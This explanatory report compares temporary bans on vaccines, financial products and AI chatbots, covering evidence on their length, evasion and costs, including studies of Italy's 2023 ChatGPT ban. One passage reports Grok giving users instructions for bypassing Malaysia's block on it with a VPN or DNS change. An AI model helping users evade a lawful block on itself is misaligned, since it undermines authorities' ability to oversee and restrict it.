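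### Suspending a licensed medicine

A company must prove in trials that a medicine is safe and effective enough before selling it, so an authority that wants to stop a licensed medicine has to overturn a regulator's earlier finding.

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates most new medicines and the European Commission licenses them. If a country thinks urgent action is essential to protect health, it can suspend a medicine's use on its own territory, but it must tell the Commission and the EMA by the next working day. The EMA's safety committee then reviews the evidence, and the Commission decides for the whole EU. The Commission can restrict the medicine during the review, but to suspend the licence it generally has to find that the medicine's benefits no longer outweigh its risks.

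In the United States, the health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", but must then offer the company a speedy hearing. The DEA's temporary power has nearly the same wording, and the DEA has used it 132 times by the count above. Health secretaries appear to have used theirs only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977, and that suspension became permanent the following year.

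The FDA has a separate power to suspend the licence of a vaccine or other biological product. It often doesn't need to issue a formal order because companies and doctors tend to follow its advice. In February 2005, for example, the makers of the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri took it off the market after patients developed a rare brain infection. The FDA let it return in June 2006 under a programme that restricts who may prescribe it and monitors patients who take it.

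### The vaccine pauses of 2021

On 11 March 2021 Denmark stopped using AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots in vaccinated people. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. Three days later the EMA's safety committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks and that it did not raise the overall risk of clots. But the committee could not rule out a link with a very rare kind of clot that occurs with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination on 19 March.

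The link turned out to be real. On 7 April the EMA said that doctors and patients should treat these clots as a very rare side effect. By then it had received 222 reports of the two main types of clot among about 34 million people vaccinated in Europe, roughly one for every 150,000. France and Germany had already limited the vaccine to older people, who were less likely to suffer the clots and more likely to die of Covid-19.

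The US pause on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine followed a similar course. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended stopping its use after about 6.8 million doses had been given and six women had developed the same kind of clot. During the pause, doctors who now knew what to look for found more cases, raising the total to 15, three of them fatal. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April and added a warning. In May 2022, after further cases, the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another one.

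Investigators therefore found a danger during both pauses, and both pauses ended within days because the authorities could compare that danger with a large and measurable benefit. Vaccination programmes record who received which product, so investigators could quickly calculate the rate of harm. The DEA rarely has a comparable figure, since nobody records how many people have taken an illegal drug without coming to harm.

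The pauses coincided with a loss of trust. In YouGov polls shortly after the AstraZeneca pause, 61 per cent of French respondents, 55 per cent of Germans and 52 per cent of Spaniards called the vaccine unsafe. In Britain, which had not paused it, 77 per cent called it safe. In the United States, a survey by the health research group KFF in late April 2021 found that 46 per cent of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69 per cent for each of its two rivals.

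These figures combine the effect of the pause with that of the news about clots, which people would have heard anyway. French opinion was already sceptical of the AstraZeneca vaccine before March, and British opinion favoured a vaccine developed at Oxford. Confidence in the other vaccines held up much better, so the harm was mostly limited to the paused vaccine. Supporters of the pauses argue that hiding a known risk would have done more damage once it came out. That is plausible, but no country's experience provides a clean test.

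### Ixchiq in 2025

Ixchiq, a vaccine made by the French company Valneva, contains a live, weakened form of the chikungunya virus, which is spread by mosquitoes and causes fever and severe joint pain. In spring 2025 regulators learned of 17 serious reactions in people aged 62 to 89, two of whom had died. On 7 May the EMA temporarily barred the vaccine's use in people aged 65 and over, and on 9 May the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause for those aged 60 and over.

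On 11 July the EMA lifted its age limit and advised doctors to give the vaccine only to people at significant risk of infection. The FDA ended its pause on 6 August with a stronger warning on the label, but on 22 August it suspended the vaccine's licence after further reports of serious reactions.

| Measure | Length | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca vaccine, Germany, France and Italy | 4 days | Lifted on conditions |
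| AstraZeneca vaccine, Denmark | 34 days | Made permanent |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, United States | 10 days | Lifted on conditions |
| Ixchiq for older people, EU | 65 days | Lifted on conditions |
| Ixchiq for older people, United States | 89 days | Lifted on conditions, then licence suspended after 16 days |

Authorities can reach different decisions on much the same evidence when the benefit of a product differs. Denmark had few Covid-19 cases in April 2021 and other vaccines on the way, so it could do without AstraZeneca's. Chikungunya rarely spreads within the mainland United States, so most Americans have less to gain from Ixchiq than people in places with outbreaks, such as the French island of Réunion.

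These five measures are not enough to calculate a success rate. Suspensions of medicines are harder to count than temporary drug controls because they take many legal forms, from a national pause to a recommendation to a company's own withdrawal, and no single list identifies them. The cases suggest that regulators often lift such measures after changing the label or limiting who may use the product, though phenformin never came back.

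### Why the endings differ

The most important difference is whether the product has lawful users. The DEA's temporary power excludes approved medicines, so the people who lose a drug are usually in no position to object. When users have some standing, the result changes. Kratom's users stopped the 2016 plan and secured an exemption for the plant in 2026. MDMA's therapists won in court, though they did not keep the drug. A suspended vaccine has millions of potential recipients, and the health ministries that ordered it usually want urgently to use it. The authority that stops it therefore sees much of the harm its decision causes.

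The burden of proof also falls on different parties. For a licensed medicine, the authority has to show that something has changed since the approval. For a drug in Schedule I, anyone who wants it removed has to show that it has a medical use or no potential for abuse, according to GAO. That evidence is hard to produce because the ban itself restricts research. The four opioids that the DEA controlled in August 2026 included SR-17018, which came out of federally funded work on safer painkillers and addiction treatments. Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) warned that the order could obstruct that work. The group campaigns against drug prohibition, so it had reason to stress the harm to research, but researchers in GAO's study described the same difficulty.

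Finally, a medicine has a known maker with a reason to cooperate. Valneva or AstraZeneca could supply data, accept a new warning and continue selling. The makers of a synthetic cannabinoid are often anonymous and can more easily switch to a new molecule than defend the old one.

ChatGPT resembled a vaccine in that it had many lawful users and a company willing to change it, and Italy's ban ended within weeks. Clothoff is closer to a designer drug because its operator is hard to reach and it has little lawful use that anyone would defend, and the order against it lasted longer than the one against ChatGPT. DeepSeek's app has many lawful users, but its maker refused to cooperate, and Italy appears not to have lifted its order. In these cases, the maker's willingness to supply evidence and make changes seems to have mattered more than the number of users.

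AI bans are harder to end well than bans on medicines because most chatbots reach the public without large trials. AstraZeneca's vaccine had been through such trials before anyone paused it, so the EMA could weigh the new risk against a benefit that researchers had already measured. An authority that bans an untested chatbot has to assess both the risk and the benefit after the ban has started, while the product that could supply the evidence is switched off.

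## Temporary bans in finance

The effects of a ban are easier to measure in finance than in medicine or AI, where nobody can say precisely how much harm a ban on a drug or a chatbot has prevented. Markets record every trade, so economists can compare banned and unbanned investments day by day. Financial regulators use three kinds of temporary ban.

| Mechanism | What it stops | Trigger | Time limit | Usual ending |
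|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading suspension | All trading in one company's shares | Suspected manipulation or unreliable information | 10 business days in the US | Lapsed, often with a stock exchange's own halt to follow |
| Short-selling ban | Bets on falling share prices | A market crash | 30 calendar days in the US, three months at a time in the EU | Lapsed or lifted when markets calm down |
| Product intervention | Sales to ordinary customers | Evidence that most customers lose money | 12 months in the UK, three months at a time for the EU regulator until 2022 | Made permanent |

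Short-selling bans made trading more expensive and mostly failed to hold up prices. Product interventions have done better, though the evidence for them is weaker.

### Suspending one company's shares

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in almost any security, meaning a share or other tradable investment, when it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It can do this without hearing from the company first. Baker McKenzie's *U.S. SEC Halts Trading in 3 Penny Stocks Tied to Cryptocurrency* (2018) describes a typical case, in which the SEC suspended trading in the stocks of three tiny companies after they announced that they had acquired top-rated assets from the subsidiary of a cryptocurrency investor.

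The SEC has recently used this power against companies listed on the largest exchanges. Between September 2025 and February 2026 it suspended trading in 14 companies based in Asia over suspected "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a share and sell at the peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026). Shares in one of them, QMMM Holdings, had risen nearly 1,000 per cent in less than three weeks after people promoted them on social media.

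In nearly all these cases, the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq then halted trading indefinitely. A halt protects new buyers from a manipulated price, but it also prevents existing shareholders from selling. Several companies have answered the exchanges' questions in the hope of trading again. However, the manipulators may have no connection to the company, in which case it has little to fix.

The SEC once kept a Canadian company's shares off the market for over a year by issuing a new ten-day suspension each time the last one expired. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. Trading halts by the exchanges now have much the same effect as those renewals, and a former SEC official told Bloomberg that the timing of the halts suggested coordination with the agency. A time limit on one authority's bans therefore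 does little if another body can continue them.

### The US short-selling ban of 2008

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. Politicians and regulators often blame short sellers when prices collapse, because their selling adds to the fall. Most financial economists consider short sellers useful because they look for overvalued companies and trade on what they find.

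On 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC banned short sales of 797 financial companies' shares. It used an emergency power that limited the ban to ten business days at first and 30 calendar days in total. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) describes a hasty operation. Three days after the order, the SEC handed the list to the stock exchanges, which added companies with large lending arms, such as General Motors and General Electric. Eight companies asked to be removed. The SEC extended the ban once, until three business days after the government's bank rescue became law, and it lapsed on 8 October after 14 trading days.

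Boehmer and colleagues paired each of 727 banned shares with an unbanned one on the same exchange that had a similar market value and trading volume. Both shares in a pair went through the crisis at the same time, so a gap that opened between them when the ban began was probably due to the ban.

Their main measure was the effective spread, which is the cost of buying a share and selling it again at once:

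2 × |*P* − *M*| / *M*

Here *P* is the trade price and *M* is the midpoint between the best prices that buyers and sellers offer. A wide spread is a sign of low liquidity, meaning that investors must pay extra to trade quickly.

Among the largest quarter of banned companies, short selling fell by about 77 per cent. Their average spread was 76 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) during the ban and 29 at other times, compared with 30 and 23 for the paired companies. This suggests that the ban widened the spread by about 40 basis points, or 35 in the full statistical model, which adjusts for other differences. An investor who bought and resold $10,000 of the banned shares would have paid about $76 during the ban instead of $29. Spreads for the smallest companies barely changed.

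The likely cause is that the ban also applied to traders the SEC had not meant to stop. The agency had exempted registered market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time. By 2008 many computerised traders were doing the same job informally, without an exemption. When they had to withdraw, the remaining dealers faced less competition, and their estimated earnings per trade rose.

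Banned shares rose 6.7 per cent on the first day of the ban, compared with 3.5 per cent for their pairs. Two findings suggest that the larger rise was due to news of the bank rescue, which came out at the same time, rather than to the ban. Banned shares did not fall back when short selling resumed, although they should have if the ban had been keeping their prices up. And 62 companies that joined the list later, most of them not banks, did worse than their pairs while the ban lasted.

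Pairing cannot remove the whole problem, because the SEC had chosen the companies in the most trouble. When Boehmer and colleagues compared companies only within the same industry, they had just 62 pairs, and the estimated effect on spreads fell to 10 basis points, which was borderline statistically significant. The end of the ban is better evidence because there was less other news that week. Spreads on all but the smallest banned companies narrowed immediately.

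SEC chairman Christopher Cox had said the order would "restore equilibrium to markets", but on 31 December he told Reuters that "the commission would not do it again". Beber and Pagano (2011) quote both statements at the start of *Short-Selling Bans around the World*.

### Thirty countries compared

Beber and Pagano used differences in how regulators reacted to the same crisis. Some banned short sales of financial companies' shares, some banned them for every company, and some did nothing. The bans also began and ended on different dates. The study covers 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009.

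Bans on all short sales were associated with a rise in spreads of 1.98 percentage points, compared with an average spread of 4.05 per cent. Much of that rise had other causes, since trading became more expensive nearly everywhere. In the 12 countries that banned short sales of financial shares only, Beber and Pagano estimated a rise of 2.75 points before adjusting for each day's general market conditions and 0.46 points afterwards, so about five sixths of the apparent effect came from the crisis. The remaining 0.46 points is still substantial compared with the sample's median spread of 1.24 per cent.

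A harder problem is that regulators may impose bans just when liquidity is about to fall anyway. To address this, Beber and Pagano used earlier measures of banks' default risk and general financial stress to predict how likely each country was to impose a ban. The predicted bans were also associated with wider spreads, by 0.31 points. The method assumes that earlier bank stress affected later spreads only through the ban. That is debatable in a banking crisis, so the result is better read as support for the other estimates than as proof.

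The bans did not raise share prices in any country except possibly the United States, where the bank rescue makes their effect hard to isolate. They also made prices slower to reflect news. If a price already reflects everything investors know, its next move should be unpredictable. Statistical tests were consistent with unpredictable moves for 53 per cent of shares not under a ban, but only 39 per cent of shares under one.

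Both studies found that bans damaged liquidity, but Beber and Pagano found the greatest harm among small companies, and Boehmer and colleagues found it among larger ones. The studies measured largely different bans. Boehmer and colleagues point out that Japan and South Korea, which banned short selling in all shares for more than seven months, account for 62 per cent of the ban days in the international sample, while the United States accounts for 1 per cent.

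Requiring short sellers to disclose their positions was milder than a ban and worked better. Where regulators did this, spreads narrowed by 0.65 points in the first estimate and by 0.50 after the adjustment for daily conditions. Regulators who wanted calmer markets in 2008 could have required disclosure without a ban.

### Europe in 2020

European regulators had this evidence, and several banned short selling again when share prices crashed in March 2020. A 2012 EU regulation lets national authorities impose such bans for up to three months at a time. The authorities introduced most of the bans between 13 and 17 March and extended them several times, according to a study by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, and its French counterpart. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Greece and Austria imposed bans, all of which ended on 18 May, while Germany and the United Kingdom imposed none, according to *Banning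 Cassandra from the Market?* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020).

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, compared shares covered by short-selling bans with similar shares that were not, before and during the bans. ESMA's *The 2020 Short Selling Bans* (2022) found that the bans widened spreads by 7.5 per cent, for example from 20 basis points to 21.5. That is far less than the damage in the United States in 2008.

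*Market impacts of the 2020 short selling bans* (Spolaore and Le Moign, 2023), the published version of this research, adds that trading volumes fell and prices became less volatile. The drop in volatility is the only sign that the bans did some of what regulators wanted. There was no evidence that the bans affected price levels, and the harm to liquidity lasted after they ended. That harm was worse for large companies, which fits the American result better than the international one.

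*Banning Cassandra from the Market?*, the paper behind the Oxford post, is even less favourable to the bans. It found that banned shares became harder to trade and earned lower returns than unbanned ones. The bans covered whole markets, so the comparison shares came from other countries. Italy and Spain were having a worse epidemic than Germany that spring, so some of the gap in returns may come from the virus. Even so, neither study found that the bans held prices up.

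### South Korea's long bans

South Korea has used short-selling bans more than almost any other country. Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Net Foreign Purchases Does Not Justify the Short Selling Ban* lists three crisis bans, which lasted eight months from October 2008, three months from August 2011 and more than 13 months from March 2020. In May 2021 the regulator allowed short selling again, but only in the large companies in the main share indexes.

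South Korea imposed a full ban on short selling again on 6 November 2023, this time without a market crash. The regulator had found foreign banks selling shares they had not borrowed, which is illegal in Korea, and it wanted time to build a system to detect this. The ban was due to end in June 2024, but the government extended it to 30 March 2025, so it lasted almost 17 months.

Critics saw a political motive in the ban, since many small investors in Korea blame short sellers for their losses and a general election was due in April 2024. The Blue Roof's *Short Selling Returns to a Battered Stock Market* calls it a transparent attempt to pander to small investors. Asiamoney's *Korea’s short-selling ban shows power of retail* warned that it might keep Korea from being promoted to "developed market" status by MSCI, whose indexes many foreign funds follow.

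Korea changed its short-selling rules during the ban. Large traders now need systems that prevent sales of shares they have not borrowed, and a new computerised system supports the whole market, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Stock Short Selling to be Fully Reinstated from March 31* (2025). Kaohoon International's *South Korea Introduces Detection Systems and Measures to Prevent Illegal Short Selling* reports that institutions must return borrowed shares within 90 days, renewable up to 12 months, and borrow on the same terms as individuals. In effect, Korea lifted the ban conditionally, although the conditions applied to traders instead of a provider.

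There is much less evidence on this ban than on the earlier ones. The main share index fell 3.0 per cent on the day short selling returned, but this is weak evidence that the ban had been supporting prices, because Japan's main index fell about 4 per cent the same day as investors waited for new American tariffs. AIMA, an association of hedge funds, quotes a market professional who says the return of short selling brought back foreign investors and improved liquidity. AIMA's members make money from short selling, so this claim needs independent support.

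Soon after the 2023 ban on short selling began, Asia Business Daily quoted researchers at the Korea Capital Market Institute who had already concluded that such bans reduced trading and made prices less accurate and more volatile. The newspaper also noted that investors could not sell short most of the stocks involved in a large manipulation scandal in April 2023. Without short sellers, fewer people have a reason to challenge an inflated price.

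The 2023 ban is hard to study because it covered every company, leaving no unbanned Korean shares for comparison. Banning everything at once removes a regulator's best way to find out whether the ban worked.

### Binary options and contracts for difference

Product intervention applies to sellers. In January 2018 ESMA gained the power to ban or restrict the sale of a financial product across the EU for three months at a time. It first used this power on two products that online firms were selling to the public.

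A binary option is a bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether gold will be above a certain price in an hour, and it pays a fixed sum or nothing. A contract for difference (CFD) pays customers the change in an asset's price between two moments, or charges them if the price moves against them. Firms let customers hold CFDs worth many times the money they put down. At 30 times, a 3.3 per cent price move against them wipes out their whole stake.

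According to ESMA (2018), national regulators had found that 74 to 89 per cent of ordinary customers' CFD accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer. They also found consistent losses on binary options. ESMA asked for comments on 18 January 2018 and received almost 18,500. Latham & Watkins' *First Use of ESMA Temporary Product Intervention Measures* (2018) suggests that the consultation was a formality, since ESMA went ahead regardless. The number of replies is a poor guide to the merits, though. Many respondents objected to the CFD limits, while some consumer representatives wanted a complete ban.

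ESMA banned the sale of binary options to ordinary customers from 2 July 2018. It let firms go on selling CFDs from 1 August under five restrictions:

- a cap on the size of a position, from 30 times the customer's stake for major currencies down to twice the stake for cryptocurrencies
- a duty to close a customer's positions once the account falls to half the minimum stake
- a guarantee that customers cannot lose more than is in the account
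- limits on bonuses and other incentives to trade
- a standard warning that states what percentage of the firm's own customers lose money

The binary options ban took effect 165 days after the request for comments, and regulators had worried about these products for years. The AI bans of 2026 were faster, coming 3 and 12 days after launch.

ESMA renewed both measures three times and let them lapse in July 2019. By then nearly every national regulator in the EU had adopted permanent rules or was about to, and most of these rules matched ESMA's. Temporary drug controls usually become permanent too, but a single agency issues both the temporary and the permanent order. With the ESMA measures, each national regulator had to make its own decision, and some chose different rules.

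ESMA's *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020) reports that the authorised market for selling binary options to the public disappeared. It also reports that CFD customers opened fewer accounts, traded less and paid significantly lower costs. Firms had to close positions automatically less often, and fewer accounts fell below zero. The share of accounts that made a profit stayed about the same, so the rules limited customers' losses without making them better at trading.

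This is weaker evidence than the research on short selling. ESMA was judging its own measures, and for CFDs it compared each period with the same months a year earlier, without a control group. The cryptocurrency boom of late 2017 had faded by then, so some customers would have left anyway. The result for binary options is more secure because the disappearance of the legal market can be shown without a control group.

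Customers and firms also found ways around the rules. More customers asked for "professional" status, which removed their protection, and some firms promoted this. Other firms referred clients to companies outside the EU or sold similar bets in a different legal form. For binary options, there were few new professionals compared with the number of earlier customers. Nobody knows how many people moved to unregulated foreign firms, because those firms do not report to European authorities. The customers who moved are probably worse off than before.

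### Mini-bonds in Britain

A mini-bond is a loan that members of the public make to a company, often at a high interest rate, and usually cannot sell to anyone else. In January 2019 a British seller, London Capital & Finance, collapsed. According to Portfolio Adviser's *FCA makes mass-marketing ban for mini-bonds permanent* (2020), the collapse left more than 11,600 investors short of £237 million, or about £20,000 each.

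The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds for 12 months from 1 January 2020. The FCA said it skipped consultation so that the ban would be in force before the season when savers choose tax-free investments. The ban covered the riskier kind of mini-bond, where the seller lends the money on, invests it in other companies or buys property. Firms could still promote these to wealthy or experienced investors if they stated the risks and costs, according to the FCA's *Temporary intervention on the marketing of speculative mini-bonds to retail investors*.

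The FCA prepared the permanent rule while the temporary one was running. According to its *High-risk investments* (2020), it consulted from 18 June to 1 October and published its final rules on 10 December. They took effect on 1 January 2021, so there was no gap between the temporary and permanent rules. The consultation led to changes, including an extension to some rarely traded listed bonds.

The temporary ban came eleven months after the collapse, too late to help the people who had already lost their savings. There is no known estimate of the losses it prevented. It probably helped mainly by stopping other firms from selling similar bonds during the year it would have taken to make an ordinary rule.

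### Why the two records differ

ESMA and the FCA acted against particular products that regulators already had reason to think were bad for buyers. A short-selling ban, by contrast, stops an activity that many people use for purposes such as supplying liquidity or protecting themselves against a fall in prices, and it raises costs for everyone who trades with them. ESMA also narrowed its ban at the first renewal, exempting binary options that ran for at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus and gave the seller no stake in the customer's loss.

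ESMA also had loss figures before it acted, so it could judge the results against them. When the SEC announced its ban, it asserted that short selling was contributing to price falls "unrelated to true price valuation". Banks were failing that week, so nobody could know how much of the fall was unjustified. The SEC also targeted the general level of bank share prices, which depended on many things besides short selling.

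Part of the difference is that ESMA spent months on its decision and the SEC had days, so one would expect ESMA to make fewer mistakes. Independent economists have also studied short-selling bans far more rigorously than anyone has studied the ban on binary options. AI regulators who want to act within days are closer to the SEC's position, but they could improve it by collecting figures on use and harm before an emergency, as Europe's national regulators had done with customers' losses.

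### The argument about expiry dates

Some bans in this section went better than others. The rules on extending a ban explain more of this difference than end dates do, because every ban had an end date from the start.

| Ban | Rule on extension | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SEC suspension of one company | No repeat on the same facts | Lapses after ten business days |
| SEC short-selling ban, 2008 | 30 calendar days in total | Lapsed after 14 trading days |
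| ESMA, binary options and CFDs | Review every three months | Three renewals, with changes at the first |
| FCA, mini-bonds | 12 months, with no immediate repeat | Permanent rule ready three weeks before the end |
| South Korea, short selling | Extension by the regulator | Five years for smaller companies |

The SEC's ban did harm, but the law kept it short. Korea banned short selling in smaller companies in March 2020 as an emergency response to the pandemic and did not lift the ban until March 2025. Each extension seemed small, and a regulator who ended the ban would have taken the blame for the next fall in prices.

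ESMA told the European Commission that a three-month limit left too little time to collect data from every member state, analyse them and translate a decision into all the EU's languages. It added that a product harmful enough to ban was unlikely to become safe even within six months. Firms complained that they had to rebuild their systems for rules that might soon disappear. EU lawmakers had already agreed that, from 2022, ESMA would review its measures every six months, and could renew them yearly after two renewals. ESMA asked for 18 months, or for a way to make its measures permanent across the EU.

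These arguments are good for binary options, which work the same way from year to year, but weaker for AI products, because a provider can update a chatbot overnight and the update may remove the reason for a ban. Italy's order against DeepSeek has no end date, so the regulator does not have to check whether the app still handles data as it did in January 2025.

If the limit is short, however, a provider may wait for the ban to expire, as Worldcoin could have done. Requiring fresh evidence for each renewal addresses both problems. The authority can continue the ban for as long as the danger lasts, but it must review the current version of the product each time. The FRONTIER Act would apply this rule to its 90-day orders.

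## What a ban stops, what it costs and when it is worth it

For AI products, the closest equivalent to the research on short-selling bans is a handful of studies of Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. These studies measure what users lost. The harm a ban prevents is harder to establish, partly because it depends on how much use the ban stops, which depends on where the authority cuts the product off.

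### Points of control

A chatbot reaches its users through several companies. The operator runs the model on its computers, an app store delivers the app, an internet provider carries the traffic, and payment and hosting firms keep the operator in business. An authority can direct a ban at any of them.

| Point of control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, in one country | Use from that country's internet addresses | Users who appear to be abroad, and use abroad that harms people at home |
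| Provider, worldwide | All use of the product on the provider's computers | Rival products and downloaded copies of the model |
| App stores | New installations | Installed apps, the website and store accounts from other countries |
| Internet providers | Connections to the product's own web address | Simple changes of settings, and the same model inside another service |
| Payment and hosting firms | The operator's income or its servers | Free tools, other ways to pay and a move to another host |

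The provider has the most control because nobody can use its computers without its consent. In 2023 OpenAI refused connections from Italian internet addresses, but an address shows only roughly where a person is. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so a student in Milan can appear to be in Zurich. A worldwide shutdown, like Anthropic's in June 2026, prevents this workaround but also cuts off users everywhere else.

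Removing an app from app stores only stops new installations. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek left the installed app and the website working, and users whose store account belonged to another country could still download the app, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. The regulator knew that existing users were not affected, as The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reported, but it said that a full ban could be controversial while it was still investigating whether DeepSeek did any harm. Stopping new installations may be a sensible compromise for a product that is gaining users quickly, but it doesn't protect people who are already sending their questions to China.

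Internet providers usually block websites through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. A phone has to look up a website's numerical address before opening it, and most phones use their internet provider's directory by default. A DNS block removes or falsifies the site's entry, so the look-up fails. The site keeps running, and a user who switches to a different directory, such as the free ones from Google and Cloudflare, may get the right address again.

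The Malaysian block on Grok had this weakness too. Like the Philippine block, it also left Grok working inside X. Reporters for the Malaysian technology site TRP showed this a day after the block began, in *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026). eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* quotes a reply on X in which Grok itself generated instructions for evading the ban, describing the block as "easy to bypass with a VPN or DNS tweak". The reporters' test is better evidence than this reply, because a chatbot's account of its own network is unreliable.

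Because the makers of undressing apps are often hard to find, American officials have turned to the companies that distribute the apps. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 such apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. Chiu gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. He also wanted them to stop handling the developers' payments and to check regularly for replacement apps, TechSpot reported. Google said it had removed all five apps from its store and restricted searches for words such as "nudify". Apple said it had removed three and was closing their developers' accounts.

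The stores could have found these apps without a letter. In April the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, had found similar ones by searching for "nudify" and "undress", although both stores prohibit such apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). An order to a store therefore works best if it also requires the store to keep looking, as Chiu demanded, because a developer can return under another name.

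Payment firms have so far faced requests more than orders. In August 2025 California's attorney general and 47 others wrote to payment and search companies about fake pornography, mainly to ask what they were doing about it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). Suing the operator can work when a court can reach it. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) credits a lawsuit and investigation with taking ten sites offline. One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to a permanent court order and $100,000 in penalties.

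None of these measures works on a model whose developer has published the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own or rented hardware, and nobody can recall the copies. An authority can still ask hosting sites to stop offering the weights, which slows new downloads.

How much a gap in a ban matters depends on whether it lets the harm continue. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models, but a person who runs a copy at home sends no data to the company, so private copies do not undermine an order about data transfers. Undressing tools do harm through the pictures they make, and a private copy makes them just as well as a public app. A private copy is also harder for the police to notice.

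### How many Italians got round the ChatGPT ban

Nobody has counted them. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, by the Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), comes closest to measuring them. It combines data from other EU countries whose earlier figures had moved in a similar way to Italy's, and measures how far Italy diverged from that combination after the ban.

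On Monday 3 April, the first working day, Google searches for VPNs were 52 points above what the stand-in predicted, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Google scales its figures to each country's own searches, so the jump shows a burst of interest but not how many people searched. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the searches faded because people had found what they needed, but some may have given up, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

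They also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. About 9 per cent more Italians than predicted connected through Tor "bridges", which are unlisted entrances to the network, while use of the ordinary entrances hardly changed. The increase is weaker evidence of people evading the ban than it seems, because the ordinary entrances would have worked as well. A bridge hides Tor use from the user's internet provider, but OpenAI was doing the blocking, and it would see only the computer where the traffic left the network.

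The economists note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. An employee who used ChatGPT for routine tasks may therefore have lost access completely, while someone at home could get around the ban in minutes.

### What Italian programmers lost

Most of the research on the costs of the ban concerns programmers, because their work is publicly recorded. GitHub, a website where they store code and work on it together, records each change with the time and the user's name. The studies compare how activity in Italy changed when the ban began with how it changed over the same days in neighbouring countries. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed in the same way as in the neighbouring countries.

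The first paper appeared on 20 April 2023, while ChatGPT was still unavailable, and reported that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban. That figure refers only to the chance that a user would publish a release, a finished version of a program for others to install. Kreitmeir and Raschky had data on 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France. On a given day, about 2.4 per cent of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error allows a fall of anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent.

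Broader measures of these users' activity did not change significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect, and the effect on the others had disappeared by the third working day. The economists think people spent the first two working days looking for a way round the ban.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is a larger study that replaces the same economists' first paper. It covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users kept up their output but closed fewer "issues", the entries that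 track bugs and small tasks. That drop, 0.8 points from 2.0, was only just significant by a lenient test.

Beginners may gain from losing ChatGPT because they are the least able to spot a bad answer and may lose hours to it. The paper cites an experiment in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. The economists admit that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

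A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), came to nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It measured output as the total of the projects each user started, the changes they saved and the changes they proposed to others. Italian output was 6.4 per cent lower during the ban, and 8.7 per cent lower in its first week. Output was 15.2 per cent lower among the newest quarter of users, while the other three quarters showed no significant change.

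The average Italian in the data made about six such contributions a week, so a 6.4 per cent drop means roughly one fewer every two and a half weeks. Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italians started using 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though that result is statistically weak. After ChatGPT returned, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6 per cent more than before the ban.

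### Why the studies of programmers disagree

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 paper | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Before the ban | 4 working days | 8 weeks |
| During the ban | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of contributions per week |
| "Beginners" | Newer half of accounts | Newest quarter of accounts |
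| Overall output | No significant change | Down 6.4 per cent |
| Beginners' output | Up by about a tenth at first | Down 15.2 per cent |

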